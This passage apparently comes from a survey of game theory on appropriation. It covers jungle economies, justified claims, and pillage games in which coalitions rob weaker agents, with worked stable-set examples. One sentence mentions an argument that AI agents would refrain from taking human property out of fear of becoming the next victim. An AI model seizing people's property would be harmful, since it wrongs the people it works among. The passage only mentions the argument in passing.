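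The possibility of coercion can hurt a weaker agent even when property rights secure the initial allocation. Suppose agent 1 starts with $(4, 0.1)$, just outside the contested region, and agent 2, the weaker agent, starts with $(0, 3.9)$ and makes the offer. If coercion were impossible, agent 2 could get about 3.37 units of each good. But that trade would leave agent 1 with so little that the new allocation would be contested, and agent 1 could use force to get more. To prevent this, agent 2 must leave agent 1 more than 2.29 units of each good and keep less than 1.71.

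In the worked example, the border of the contested region protects agent 2 from losing everything. Houba and Luttens assume this border, and if every allocation were contested, agent 1 would take it all. In an appendix, they derive a border from the effort and risk of coercion. The stronger agent has to exert effort, its attempt may fail, and it tries only if the likely gain is worth the effort. They expect the strongest agent to have more trouble coercing the second strongest than the weakest, so the weakest would have the least protection of this kind.

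In all these cases, bargaining leads to an efficient allocation, and agent 2's weakness affects only how much it gets. *Exchange Efficiency with Weak Ownership Rights* (Bar-Gill and Persico, 2016) similarly shows that exchange can be efficient however well or badly the law protects owners. *Bargaining without Property Rights* reports an experiment on how the gains are divided, in which takers demanded more than half of a good's value, even under conditions that reduced their demands.

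### When either side might win

In the models so far, the stronger agent always wins, or at least only the stronger agent can attack. Schwarz (2019), in *From Jungle to Civilized Economy*, drops both assumptions. Either party to a contest may win, and Houba and Luttens explain that the winner imposes the division it likes best. The agents are alike in how they fight and in their attitude to risk, so they put in equal effort and each wins with probability one half. Both do better by settling, since fighting uses effort.

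The settlement follows a rule from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, for two people who claim the same garment. Suppose there are 100 units, A claims all of them and B claims 50. By claiming only 50, B concedes the other 50 to A. They divide the 50 units that both claim equally, so A gets 75 and B gets 25. In general, if the total is $x$ and the claims are $c_1$ and $c_2$, agent 1 gets

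$$y_1 = m_1 + \tfrac12 (x - m_1 - m_2), \quad \text{where } m_1 = \max(x - c_2, 0) \text{ and } m_2 = \max(x - c_1, 0).$$

Here $m_1$ is the amount that agent 2 concedes to agent 1, and $m_2$ is the amount that agent 1 concedes to agent 2.

With more agents, the rule requires any two of them to divide their combined share in this way. If there are 300 units and the claims are 300, 200 and 100, the agents get 150, 100 and 50. For example, the two smaller claimants get 150 between them. The one who claims 100 concedes 50 to the other, and they split the remaining 100 equally. In a basic jungle where these claims were the agents' capacities and the largest claimant was the strongest, that agent would take all 300 units.

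Schwarz also describes how a group could arrive at this division. Agents challenge whoever has the most, and that agent settles first with the challenger who has the smallest claim. This repeats until nobody gains from another challenge. The resulting division is generally inefficient, so the agents then trade, using it as their initial endowments. None of them has a reason to go back to fighting. Schwarz concludes that an exchange economy could develop out of anarchy without a social contract or a regulator.

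Small claimants do much better here than in the basic jungle, but this depends on their being able to fight as well as anyone else. They are weak only in the sense that they claim less. Uncertainty protects an agent only if it has a real chance of winning. If B won the disputed 50 units only once in a hundred fights, its expected winnings would be half a unit, before subtracting the cost of fighting, and A would have little reason to offer 25 units to avoid that fight.

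### Claims that others accept

In *Equilibrium in a civilized jungle*, Rubinstein and Yildiz (2022) return to a jungle where strength is certain and each agent gets one object, but they require the strong to justify what they take. They add a "language", which is a set of rankings of the agents, such as by wealth, intelligence or education, that society accepts as grounds for a claim. Claims to an object are judged within the group made up of its holder and everyone who prefers it to their own. An agent in this group is justifiable if at least one accepted ranking puts it alone in first place among them.

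In a civilized equilibrium, every holder of an object is justifiable and stronger than any other justifiable agent in the group. The same rankings apply to every object. Rubinstein and Yildiz think this is reasonable for objects such as offices or lecture slots, but not for jobs at different levels of an organisation.

Suppose three colleagues all prefer the large office to the medium one and the medium one to the small one. Their workplace accepts claims based on length of service and on medical need.

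| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| Length of service | Agent 3 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |
| Medical need | Agent 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |

Everyone wants the large office, but agent 3, the weakest, gets it because only agent 3 comes first on an accepted ranking. For the medium office, agent 2 can appeal to length of service and agent 1 to medical need. Both claims are valid, so the stronger of the two, agent 1, gets the office. In the basic jungle, agent 3 would have got the small office.

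Now suppose the workplace also accepts claims based on sales, and that agent 1 has sold the most and agent 3 the least. Agent 1 can now justify taking the large office and agent 2 the medium one, so agent 3 is back in the small one. Rubinstein and Yildiz prove that whenever the language includes the strength ranking or one identical to it, the only equilibrium is the ordinary jungle outcome. The same is true if the language lets every agent justify any claim by giving its own name.

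If no accepted ranking has ties, each one justifies someone in every group. The weakest agent can therefore keep an object that others want only if that agent comes first in the group on every accepted ranking. An agent in the middle of the strength order needs to come first on only one accepted ranking, provided that no stronger member of the group comes first on another.

A language can also prevent harmless trades. Rubinstein and Yildiz give an example with four agents, whose numbers again run from strongest to weakest.

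| Agent | Preferred objects, best first | Civilized equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | b |
| 2 | b, a, c, d | a |
| 3 | a, c, b, d | c |
| 4 | a, d, b, c | d |

One accepted ranking orders the agents 2, 4, 1, 3, and the other orders them 3, 1, 4, 2. Agent 2 can keep object a even though agent 1 is stronger and wants it, because the group for a includes all four agents and agent 1 doesn't come first on either ranking. Agents 1 and 2 would both prefer to swap, and this would not affect anyone else. But the swap isn't an equilibrium, because agent 2 would no longer want a. That would leave agents 1, 3 and 4 in the group for a, with agent 4 first on one ranking and agent 3 first on the other, so agent 1 would have no valid claim to it.

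Rubinstein and Yildiz identify a condition under which an efficient civilized equilibrium always exists. Agent $i$ must be stronger than agent $j$ whenever every accepted ranking places some agent who is weaker than $i$, and different from $j$, at least as high as $j$. Under this condition, the ordinary jungle equilibrium is also a civilized equilibrium. For rankings without ties, a slightly stricter version makes it the only civilized equilibrium, so the weak gain nothing from the language. When the condition fails, there are usually some preferences for which no civilized equilibrium is efficient, and there may be no equilibrium. One exception is a language with a single strict ranking, such as a waiting list. Agents then choose in the order of the list regardless of strength, and the outcome is efficient.

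The model doesn't explain why the strong obey the language. Rubinstein and Yildiz assume that an agent can use its power only if it has a valid justification. In the office example, agent 1 would gain by ignoring the rankings and moving into the large office, and agent 3 couldn't stop it. Agent 1 would also gain by getting the workplace to accept sales as a criterion, which might be easier than breaking the rules openly.

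One way to avoid the problem is to let power depend on the object. Richter and Rubinstein describe a jungle in which each house has its own strength ranking, so an agent may be able to evict someone from one house but not from another. An equilibrium always exists in this jungle, though there may be several. An agent that is the strongest at some house never ends up with one it likes less, because it could always take that house. This protection depends on the agent's ability to defend the house against everyone else, not on anyone's respect for rules.

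Another possibility is that someone enforces the rules. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) treats the protection of property as a public good that benefits everyone, whether or not they help pay for it. In its model, players acting on their own contribute nothing to this protection, while a king who funds it with a tax can end conflict completely. In a jungle, though, a king who can restrain agent 1 would be the strongest agent, and would need its own reason to respect the claims of the weak. The remaining option is for weaker agents to act together against anyone who breaks the rules, but in jungle models with a fixed ranking of individuals, they can't combine their strength.

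## Pillage games: when wealth itself gives power

In pillage games, weak agents can combine to overpower a stronger one. Power also depends on wealth, so a successful robbery makes the robbers more dangerous to everyone else and to one another. In Jordan's main example, agents who fear becoming the next victim protect a poor agent, but only if that agent isn't too poor.

### The power function

There are $n$ agents and one unit of wealth. An allocation $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ gives each agent a share of at least zero, and the shares add up to 1. Every agent always wants more, unlike the strong in the jungle, who stop taking once they have had enough.

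A power function $\pi$ gives the power $\pi(C, x)$ of each coalition $C$ at each allocation $x$. It must satisfy three axioms:

- If $C$ is part of $C'$, then $\pi(C', x) \ge \pi(C, x)$. Adding members never weakens a coalition.
- If $y_i \ge x_i$ for every member $i$ of $C$, then $\pi(C, y) \ge \pi(C, x)$. A coalition doesn't lose power if none of its members gets poorer.
- If $C$ has at least one member and $y_i > x_i$ for every member $i$ of $C$, then $\pi(C, y) > \pi(C, x)$. A coalition gains power if all its members get richer.

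Rowat and Kerber point out that a coalition's power can depend only on the wealth of its own members. If the members have the same wealth in two allocations, the second axiom applies in both directions, so the coalition's power must be the same in both.

Domination depends only on whether those who gain have more power than those who lose. If power is wealth, an agent with 0.3 of the total can rob an agent with 0.2, and the bystanders who hold the other half do not intervene.

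Jordan proved that the core contains exactly those allocations in which each agent with any wealth is at least as powerful alone as all the others combined. If an agent with wealth is weaker than the others combined, they can rob it and share the loot. If there is no such agent, any change takes wealth from an agent who could hold off everyone else.

Very few allocations pass this test when allies add to a coalition's power. If a coalition is instead only as powerful as its richest member, allies make no difference. Jordan showed that the core then contains every equal division of the wealth among any number of agents, including equal thirds.

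### Three ways to measure power

Jordan studied three other power functions in detail. In "wealth is power", a coalition's power is its total wealth:

$$\pi(C, x) = \sum_{i \in C} x_i.$$

In "strength in numbers", each member also contributes a fixed intrinsic strength $v \ge 0$, which is the same for everyone:

$$\pi(C, x) = \sum_{i \in C} (x_i + v).$$

If $v$ is greater than 1, the larger coalition always wins, because one extra member adds more power than all the wealth in the game. Wealth then matters only when the two sides are equal in number.

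The third function is named after the Cobb–Douglas production function in economics. It multiplies numbers and wealth, with $|C|$ for the number of members and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(C, x) = |C|^{\alpha} \left(\sum_{i \in C} x_i\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here a coalition without wealth has no power, however many members it has.

| Power function | Stable set with three agents |
|---|---|
| Wealth is power | $(1,0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and their permutations |
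| Strength in numbers, $0 < v < 1$ | None |
| Strength in numbers, $v > 1$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and its permutations |
| Cobb–Douglas | None |

Jordan found a unique stable set for the wealth-is-power game with any number of agents. For the strength-in-numbers game with $v > 1$, he found a stable set when the number of agents is odd.

All three functions distinguish agents only by their wealth. MacKenzie and colleagues show that a game can have several stable sets if agents also differ in intrinsic strength.

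### Three agents when wealth is power

When power is wealth, an agent can hold off all the others only if it has at least half of everything. With three agents, the core therefore consists of the three tyrannical allocations, in which one agent has everything, and the three allocations in which two agents have half each.

Every other allocation falls under one of three cases:

- One agent has more than half, but not everything. It can take the rest, so a tyrannical allocation dominates this one.
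- No agent has as much as half. Any two agents then have more than half between them, so they can rob the third and end up with half each. Both gain.
- One agent has exactly half, and the other two share the rest. If their shares differ, the richer of the two can rob the poorer and end up with half.

The core thus dominates every allocation outside it except $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ and its permutations. Any stable set must contain the core and leave out whatever the core dominates, so only these three allocations remain to consider. The table shows what happens if agents try to move from one of them to another allocation that could be in the set.

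| Change from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ to | Gainers and their power | Losers and their power |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | Agent 1: $\tfrac12$ | Agents 2 and 3: $\tfrac12$ |
| $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | Agents 2 and 3: $\tfrac12$ | Agent 1: $\tfrac12$ |
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ | Agent 2: $\tfrac14$ | Agent 3: $\tfrac14$ |
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | Agent 2: $\tfrac14$ | Agents 1 and 3: $\tfrac34$ |
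| $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ | Agent 2: $\tfrac14$ | Agent 1: $\tfrac12$ |

The gainers never have more power than the losers, and the remaining cases only swap agents 2 and 3. Since no allocation in the set could dominate $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, the set must include it. The unique stable set therefore has nine allocations, and in six of them at least one agent has nothing.

### Any number of agents

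Jordan's theorem for $n$ agents says that the unique stable set is the set of dyadic allocations. An allocation is dyadic if each agent's share is either 0 or $(\tfrac12)^k$ for some non-negative integer $k$. With four agents, these are the permutations of

$$(1,0,0,0), \quad (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0), \quad (\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,0), \quad (\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14), \quad (\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18,\tfrac18).$$

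No dyadic allocation dominates another, because an agent who moves from one dyadic share to a larger one must at least double its wealth. The gainers therefore take at least as much as they already have. All of it comes from the losers, who must have started with at least as much wealth as the gainers. *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2015) uses the same reasoning for allocations in which everyone with wealth has the same amount.

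Under the theorem, an agent can keep a very small share if there are many agents. With $n$ agents, the smallest possible positive share is $(\tfrac12)^{n-1}$, which is one eighth for four agents and $\tfrac{1}{512}$ for ten. Unless one agent has everything, the shares can add up to 1 only if an even number of agents have the smallest positive share, so at least two agents are tied for it.

Jordan also proved that stable sets are finite in every pillage game. According to Saxton's *Strictly monotonic multidimensional sequences and stable sets in pillage games* (2018), a stable set with three agents has at most 27 members, and at most 15 under some extra conditions that Rowat and Kerber impose.

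### Why the third agent keeps its quarter

At $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, agents 1 and 2 together have three times as much power as agent 3. They could rob it and divide the loot equally, which would give

$$\left(\tfrac58, \tfrac38, 0\right).$$

Both would be richer, but agent 1 would now be more powerful than agent 2 and could take everything. Agent 2's wealth would rise from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac38$ and then fall to 0. A farsighted agent 2 therefore refuses to take part.

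No other division of the loot solves this problem. Agent 1 already has half, so if it gains anything, it can rob agent 2 afterwards. If agent 2 kept all the loot, the result would be $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, where both agents are safe. But agent 1 would gain nothing, so it has no reason to help, and agent 2 can't rob agent 3 alone because the two are equally strong.

Agent 1 doesn't need an accomplice, however. It is stronger than either of the others, so it could rob agent 2 and then agent 3:

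$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14\right) \to \left(\tfrac34, 0, \tfrac14\right) \to (1, 0, 0).$$

The first robbery doesn't affect agent 3's wealth, so under the rule about neutral bystanders agent 3 would stay out of it. Jung explains that a farsighted agent 3 would help agent 2 because it expects to be the next victim. A coalition can rob only those who are strictly less powerful, and agents 2 and 3 together are exactly as powerful as agent 1, so the attack fails.

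Agent 3 thus keeps its quarter because agent 2 won't help agent 1 rob it, and because agents 2 and 3 defend each other if agent 1 attacks alone. The fear that stops agent 2 from helping also appears in an argument that AI agents would leave human property alone.

Jordan's theorem about farsighted agents makes this reasoning precise. An expectation is a function $f$ that maps each allocation $x$ to the final allocation $f(x)$ that everyone expects to follow from it. A final allocation does not change, so $f(f(x)) = f(x)$.

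Agents then judge a move from $x$ to $y$ by where it will end, which is $f(y)$. Those who have more at $f(y)$ than at $x$ support the move, and those who have less oppose it. The move succeeds if its supporters are more powerful at $x$ than its opponents. An expectation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- If $f(x)$ differs from $x$, then the move from $x$ to $f(x)$ succeeds.
- If $f(x) = x$, then no move from $x$ succeeds.

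The farsighted core is the set of allocations from which no move succeeds. Jordan proved that a set of allocations is stable if and only if it is the farsighted core for some consistent expectation.

In the example, everyone expects both $(\tfrac58, \tfrac38, 0)$ and $(\tfrac34, 0, \tfrac14)$ to lead to $(1, 0, 0)$. Only agent 1 therefore supports either robbery, while agents 2 and 3 oppose both. Each side holds half of the wealth, so neither robbery succeeds.

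### What if bystanders stay neutral?

Dutta and Vohra question the assumption that agent 3 will defend agent 2. In Jordan's account, whether agent 1 can rob agent 2 depends on what the agents expect to happen later. Dutta and Vohra instead let a coalition rob anyone less powerful than itself, regardless of what happens next, while agents whose wealth doesn't change in that step stay neutral.

The next solution concept is the farsighted stable set. One allocation farsightedly dominates another if a chain of robberies leads to it and every robber in the chain is better off at the end. Under these rules, the only farsighted stable set is the core. At $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, agent 1 robs the others one after the other. The same happens whenever two agents have different positive amounts of wealth, because a richest agent can rob a poorer one and becomes stronger with each robbery. If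 three or more agents have equal wealth, two of them can rob the rest one at a time and end up with half each.

This definition counts an allocation as unstable if any suitable chain of robberies exists, even if some of the robbers could do better by leaving the chain. Dutta and Vohra set out to fix this weakness. In their strictest alternative, everyone shares the same expectation about what happens next, and no robber can do better by joining a different robbery. The equal divisions of wealth among 1, 2, 4, 8, ... agents then form a stable set.

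With four agents, for example, each can keep a quarter. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rob agent 4 and share the loot, which gives

$$\left(\tfrac38, \tfrac38, \tfrac14, 0\right).$$

They could now rob agent 3 together and finish with half each. But either of them could instead rob agent 3 alone, and would then hold $\tfrac58$, enough to take everything from the other. Since agents 1 and 2 can't both win, at least one of them refuses to join the first robbery. The equal division lasts, and agents 3 and 4 are safe, only because agents 1 and 2 can't rely on each other to share.

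A gift can remove this distrust. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share what they took from agent 4 with agent 3, so that each of the three has a third. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can now rob anyone alone, but together they can take half each by robbing agent 3, who ends up with nothing because of the gift. Dutta and Vohra compare the gift to a Trojan horse and exclude such gifts from their model.

In the three-agent game, the poorer agents keep their quarter shares only if a bystander will act before it is attacked itself. Agent 3 has good reason to help in this model, because helping uses up no resources and agent 1 takes everything otherwise. The assumption that bystanders will help is harder to justify where fighting uses up resources, or where there are many bystanders and each can leave the defence to the others.

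Bystanders may also be too far away to help. In Jung's version of the game, agents live in different regions and can combine their power only when they are in the same region. An ordinary stable set can then include allocations such as $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ if agents 2 and 3 live apart, because agent 1 can't rob both at once. Jung considers such allocations implausible, since agent 1 could rob one and then the other. When agents are farsighted, the dyadic allocations are again the only ones that last. Those who expect to lose can gather in one region, so an attack must be strong enough to overcome all of them together.

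### When the poorest agent is too poor

Fear does not protect an agent with less than a quarter in the three-agent game. Suppose the allocation is

$$\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12 - e,\ e\right), \quad \text{where } 0 < e < \tfrac14.$$

Agent 2 is richer than agent 3, so it can rob agent 3 without help. If $e$ is 0.1, for instance, agent 2 has 0.4 and takes agent 3's 0.1. The result is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which is in the core. Agent 1 has lost nothing and is still as powerful as agent 2, so it has no reason to defend agent 3. Agent 2 is also safe from agent 1.

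The threshold is a quarter because agents 2 and 3 have half of the wealth between them. If agent 3 has more than a quarter, it is the richer of the two and can rob agent 2. They are safe from each other only when each has exactly a quarter.

This makes the balance at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ fragile. If agent 3 loses a thousandth of the total wealth to agent 2, agent 2 can take the rest of agent 3's wealth. If the thousandth goes to agent 1 instead, agent 1 has more than half and can take everything. If agent 1 loses a thousandth to agent 3, all three have less than half, and any two of them can rob the third. A small disturbance can therefore leave a poor agent with nothing, and nothing in the game restores the original balance.

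An earlier version of the model, in *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2001), protects the poor much better. Each agent has one vote per unit of wealth, and any coalition with more than half of all the wealth can take everything. The core is the same as in the 2006 game, but the unique stable set consists of every allocation in which one agent has half the wealth, along with every equal division among a number of agents that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

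In this version, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12 - e, e)$ is stable however small $e$ is. Agent 2 doesn't have a majority, so it can't rob agent 3 without agent 1's help. Agent 1 will help only for a share of the loot, but any share would give agent 1 more than half of the wealth, and it could then take everything from agent 2. Agent 2 therefore leaves agent 3 alone, out of the same fear that protects a holding of a quarter in the 2006 game.

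The two games differ in how they treat bystanders. In the 2001 game, a robbery needs the support of more than half of all wealth, so wealth that stays neutral helps block it. In the 2006 game, the robbers only have to be more powerful than their victims. A very poor agent is thus much safer under the 2001 rule. That rule isn't always more protective, though. With five agents, the allocation $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \tfrac18)$ is stable only in the 2006 game.

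The threshold also depends on how wealth translates into power. Rowat and Kerber consider a coalition whose power is the sum of the square roots of its members' wealth, so each additional unit of wealth adds less power than the last. At $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, agents 2 and 3 together have power 1, while agent 1 has about 0.71. They can rob agent 1 and end up with half each, so this allocation is no longer stable. The stable set contains $(\tfrac23, \tfrac16, \tfrac16)$ instead, where each side has power of about 0.82.

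This rule gives the poor more power per unit of wealth, but the smallest share that can last falls from a quarter to a sixth. Two poor agents now need less wealth to hold off a rich one, and if they have more than they need, they have reason to attack.

### How much to leave an ally

When each agent also has some intrinsic strength, an agent with no wealth can still be a useful ally. Under strength in numbers with $v = \tfrac13$, agent 1 has power $\tfrac56$ at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, while agents 2 and 3 together have $\tfrac76$. They can rob agent 1, so the half-and-half splits are no longer in the core.

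Now suppose agent 1 has two thirds of the wealth and therefore power 1. Agents 2 and 3 have the remaining third, which with their intrinsic strength gives them a combined power of 1. They can hold off agent 1, but only if both fight. If agent 3 has no wealth, it has nothing to lose and stays neutral. Agent 2 then has power of only $\tfrac23$, and agent 1 takes everything.

Agent 2 therefore needs agent 3 to have something worth defending. Suppose agent 3 has a small amount $c$, so the allocation is

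$$\left(\tfrac23,\ \tfrac13 - c,\ c\right).$$

If agent 2 is the richer of the two, it can take part of $c$. It would rather leave agent 3 with $\tfrac{c}{2}$ than with $c$, with $\tfrac{c}{4}$ than with $\tfrac{c}{2}$, and so on, since agent 3 will fight to keep any positive amount. But agent 2 must leave agent 3 something, and there is no smallest positive amount to leave.

This is why no stable set exists in this game. Rowat and Kerber trace the failure to this kind of endless sequence, in which each allocation dominates the one before and a tyrannical allocation dominates the limit. The same problem arises for every $v$ between 0 and 1 and for Cobb–Douglas power. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, for example, agent 1 again balances the other two when it has two thirds.

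The theory formally makes no prediction in these games, but the sequence still shows what a weak ally can expect from a richer one. Agent 2 needs agent 3's help but can buy it for almost nothing. If wealth came in coins, the sequence would presumably end with agent 3 holding a single coin.

### When numbers count more than wealth

*Stable sets in majority pillage games* examines strength in numbers with $v > 1$ for any number of agents. The robbers only have to outnumber the agents who lose, or match them in number and be richer, whereas an ordinary vote requires a majority of everyone.

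Since the agents are equally strong apart from their wealth, Jordan and Obadia look for symmetric stable sets. In a symmetric set, if one allocation belongs, so does every other that gives the same shares to different agents. They prove that there is exactly one such set when the number of agents is odd, and that it is the same as in the classic majority game. With five agents, it consists of

$$\left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0\right)$$

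and its permutations, ten allocations in all.

This set is stable for much the same reasons as the half-and-half splits with three players. In any other allocation, at least three agents have less than a third, and three of them can rob the other two. In a move within the set, as many agents would gain as lose, and those who would lose can prevent it because they have wealth and those who would gain have none.

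The two agents with nothing are not helpless, because together they outnumber any single rich agent. Suppose agents 4 and 5 rob agent 1, which gives

$$\left(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac16, \tfrac16\right).$$

They can then rob agent 3 in the same way and finish with a third each. Or they can join with agent 1 to rob both agent 2 and agent 3, which gives all three robbers a third. Either way, two of the three agents who were rich at the start end up with nothing. If these two foresee this, they resist the first robbery together. The sides are then equal in number, and the rich win because they have more wealth. The fear of being robbed next, which protects a poor agent when wealth is power, here helps the rich keep the poor out.

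The same pattern holds for any odd number of agents. The smallest possible majority shares everything equally and the rest get nothing, so with 101 agents, 51 have $\tfrac{1}{51}$ each and the other 50 have nothing. Jordan and Obadia prove that no symmetric stable set exists when the number of agents is even and at least four.

Under the "wealth is power" rule, more than half of the agents can keep something. With five agents, $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \tfrac18)$ is stable, and every agent has a share. In the majority game with five agents, two always get nothing, although all five have the same intrinsic strength, and the theory doesn't determine which two.

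## Pillage games with unequal strength: when the weakest agent ends with nothing

Kerber and colleagues analyze pillage games with three agents who differ in intrinsic strength. In some of these games the weakest agent has nothing in every stable allocation, and in many others no stable set exists.

### A separate strength for each agent

The power function is the one for strength in numbers, except that each agent $i$ has its own intrinsic strength $v_i \ge 0$:

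$$\pi(C, x) = \sum_{i \in C} (x_i + v_i).$$

Total wealth is 1, so an agent with a strength of 1 and no wealth is as powerful as one with all the wealth and no strength. Others can steal an agent's wealth but not its strength, which might come from a central location or, if the agent is a group, from its internal cohesion. Agents below are numbered from strongest to weakest unless stated otherwise, so $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge v_3$.

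Kerber and colleagues wanted a version of the theory that economists could test, and real parties are rarely equal in strength. They mention the three kingdoms that divided China between 220 and 280, and firms deciding how to share communications satellites. Rowat and Kerber suggest using data on how founders divided the equity in more than 500 new companies, many of which had three founders.

### At most two owners in the core

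By Jordan's test for the core, every agent with wealth must be at least as powerful alone as all the others combined. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both have some wealth, and let $R$ be the combined wealth and strength of everyone else. Then

$$x_1 + v_1 \ge x_2 + v_2 + R \quad \text{and} \quad x_2 + v_2 \ge x_1 + v_1 + R.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \ge 2R$, so everyone else must have no wealth and no strength. The argument works for any two owners and any number of agents. The core can therefore contain only tyrannical allocations and splits between two equally powerful agents, so a third agent never has any wealth in the core.

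With $R = 0$, the two owners must have equal power, which determines their shares:

$$x_1 = \tfrac12 (1 - v_1 + v_2), \qquad x_2 = \tfrac12 (1 + v_1 - v_2).$$

Both shares are positive only if the two strengths differ by less than 1. The stronger agent then has less wealth. For example, if $v_1 = \tfrac12$ and $v_2 = 0$, agent 1 has a quarter of the wealth, agent 2 has three quarters, and each has power $\tfrac34$. The weaker agent has the larger share because if agent 1 had any more than a quarter, it would be the more powerful of the two and could take everything.

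A tyrannical allocation, in which one agent owns all the wealth, is in the core if the owner's power, $1 + v_i$, is at least the sum of the other agents' strengths. If three agents each have a strength of 2, even an agent with all the wealth has a power of 3, which is less than the other two agents' combined strength of 4, so the core is empty.

Two-way splits are in the core only if every other agent has zero strength, because an agent with no wealth and a strength of even 0.001 can join either owner and rob the other. But the theorem doesn't rule out stable allocations with three owners outside the core, such as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ when power is wealth.

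### One strong agent and two with no strength

Suppose agent 1 has strength $v$ and the other two have none. Agent 1 can take everything if $x_1 + v > 1 - x_1$, which means

$$x_1 > \frac{1 - v}{2}.$$

To hold it off, agents 2 and 3 together need at least $\tfrac{1+v}{2}$ of the wealth, which is 75 percent if $v$ is 0.5 and 95 percent if $v$ is 0.9. If $v$ is greater than 1, even all the wealth isn't enough.

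Kerber and colleagues find the stable set for every value of $v$:

| Strength of agent 1 | Stable set | Allocations |
|---|---|---|
| $v = 0$ | $(1,0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and their permutations | 9 |
| $0 < v < \tfrac13$ | None | – |
| $\tfrac13 \le v < 1$ | The three tyrannical allocations, $(\tfrac{1-v}{2}, \tfrac{1+v}{2}, 0)$, $(\tfrac{1-v}{2}, 0, \tfrac{1+v}{2})$ and $(\tfrac{1-v}{2}, \tfrac{1+v}{4}, \tfrac{1+v}{4})$ | 6 |
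| $v = 1$ | The three tyrannical allocations and $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | 4 |
| $v > 1$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 1 |

If $v = \tfrac12$, the only stable allocation in which everyone has something is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac38, \tfrac38)$. Each weak agent has more than the strong one, and more than the $\tfrac14$ that each of the two poorer agents has at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ when nobody has any strength. As $v$ approaches 1, the weak agents' shares in this allocation approach $\tfrac12$ each.

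But the weak agents also become less likely to be able to defend themselves. If $v = \tfrac12$ and everyone starts with a third, agent 1 has power $\tfrac56$ against the others' combined $\tfrac23$ and takes everything. If all divisions of the wealth are equally likely, the chance that agent 1 can take everything is $\left(\tfrac{1+v}{2}\right)^2$, which is 25 percent if $v = 0$, 56 percent if $v = 0.5$ and 90 percent if $v = 0.9$.

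At $v = 1$, agent 1 with no wealth is as powerful as the other two agents together with all the wealth. The allocation $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ can last, but if agent 1 acquires any wealth, it can take the rest. When $v > 1$, agent 1 ends with everything no matter how the wealth is divided at the start.

No stable set exists for strengths between 0 and $\tfrac13$ because of the same endless sequence that arises when every agent has a little strength. Suppose $v = 0.2$ and the allocation is

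$$(0.05,\ 0.6,\ 0.35).$$

Agent 2 has power 0.6. Agents 1 and 3 have power 0.25 and 0.35, which also add up to 0.6, so they can hold off agent 2 as long as both fight. But agent 3 is more powerful than agent 1 and can rob it, so agent 3 wants to leave agent 1 as little as possible, but not nothing, because agent 1 fights only if it has something to lose.

Agent 1, the ally that loses its wealth here, is the only agent with any intrinsic strength. Agent 3 can rob it because $v$ is small and agent 1 is poor. Agent 3 can no longer do this once $v$ reaches $\tfrac13$. Agents 1 and 3 match agent 2 when agent 2 has $\tfrac{1+v}{2}$ of the wealth, which leaves $\tfrac{1-v}{2}$ for the two of them. When $v \ge \tfrac13$, this remainder is at most $v$, so agent 3 can't be more powerful than agent 1 even if agent 3 holds all of it.

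For $v$ above $\tfrac13$, agent 1 can rob agent 3 instead. If $v = \tfrac12$ and agent 2 has three quarters, agent 1 takes whatever agent 3 has. The resulting allocation, $(\tfrac14, \tfrac34, 0)$, is in the core. A stable set exists again partly because the strong agent can now take everything from one of the weak agents without becoming vulnerable.

All these results assume that agents 2 and 3 have exactly zero strength. If both have any strength at all, there is no stable set in any row of the table except the last. When agent 1's strength exceeds $1 + v_2 + v_3$, it can still take everything from any starting point, and its tyranny is still the only stable allocation. The prediction that agent 1 gets everything is therefore much more robust than the prediction that the weak can keep three eighths each.

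An agent can also have an advantage because the others need it as an ally. MacKenzie and colleagues adapt a standard three-agent market game in which a coalition has power 1 if it contains agent 2 and at least one other agent, and 0 otherwise. Each coalition also gets a small bonus in proportion to its wealth. The unique stable set consists of $(0,1,0)$, the three half-and-half splits and $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$. Agent 2 has no special power on its own, so the other two can hold it off if they have half of the wealth between them. In one stable allocation, $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$, they have half each and the essential agent has nothing.

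### Two strong rivals and a weak third agent

Now suppose agents 1 and 2 each have a strength of 2, and agent 3 has strength $c$, which is between 0 and 2.

If $c = 0$, the core contains $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The first two are in the core because a rival with all the wealth has power 3, while the other two agents together have power 2. The equal split is in the core because the rivals are equally powerful and agent 3 has no strength to add to either side. Agent 3 couldn't keep all the wealth, since its power would be 1 against the rivals' combined 4.

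These three allocations dominate all the others:

- If one rival has more than half of the wealth, its power is above 2.5 and the other two have less than 2.5 between them. It can take everything.
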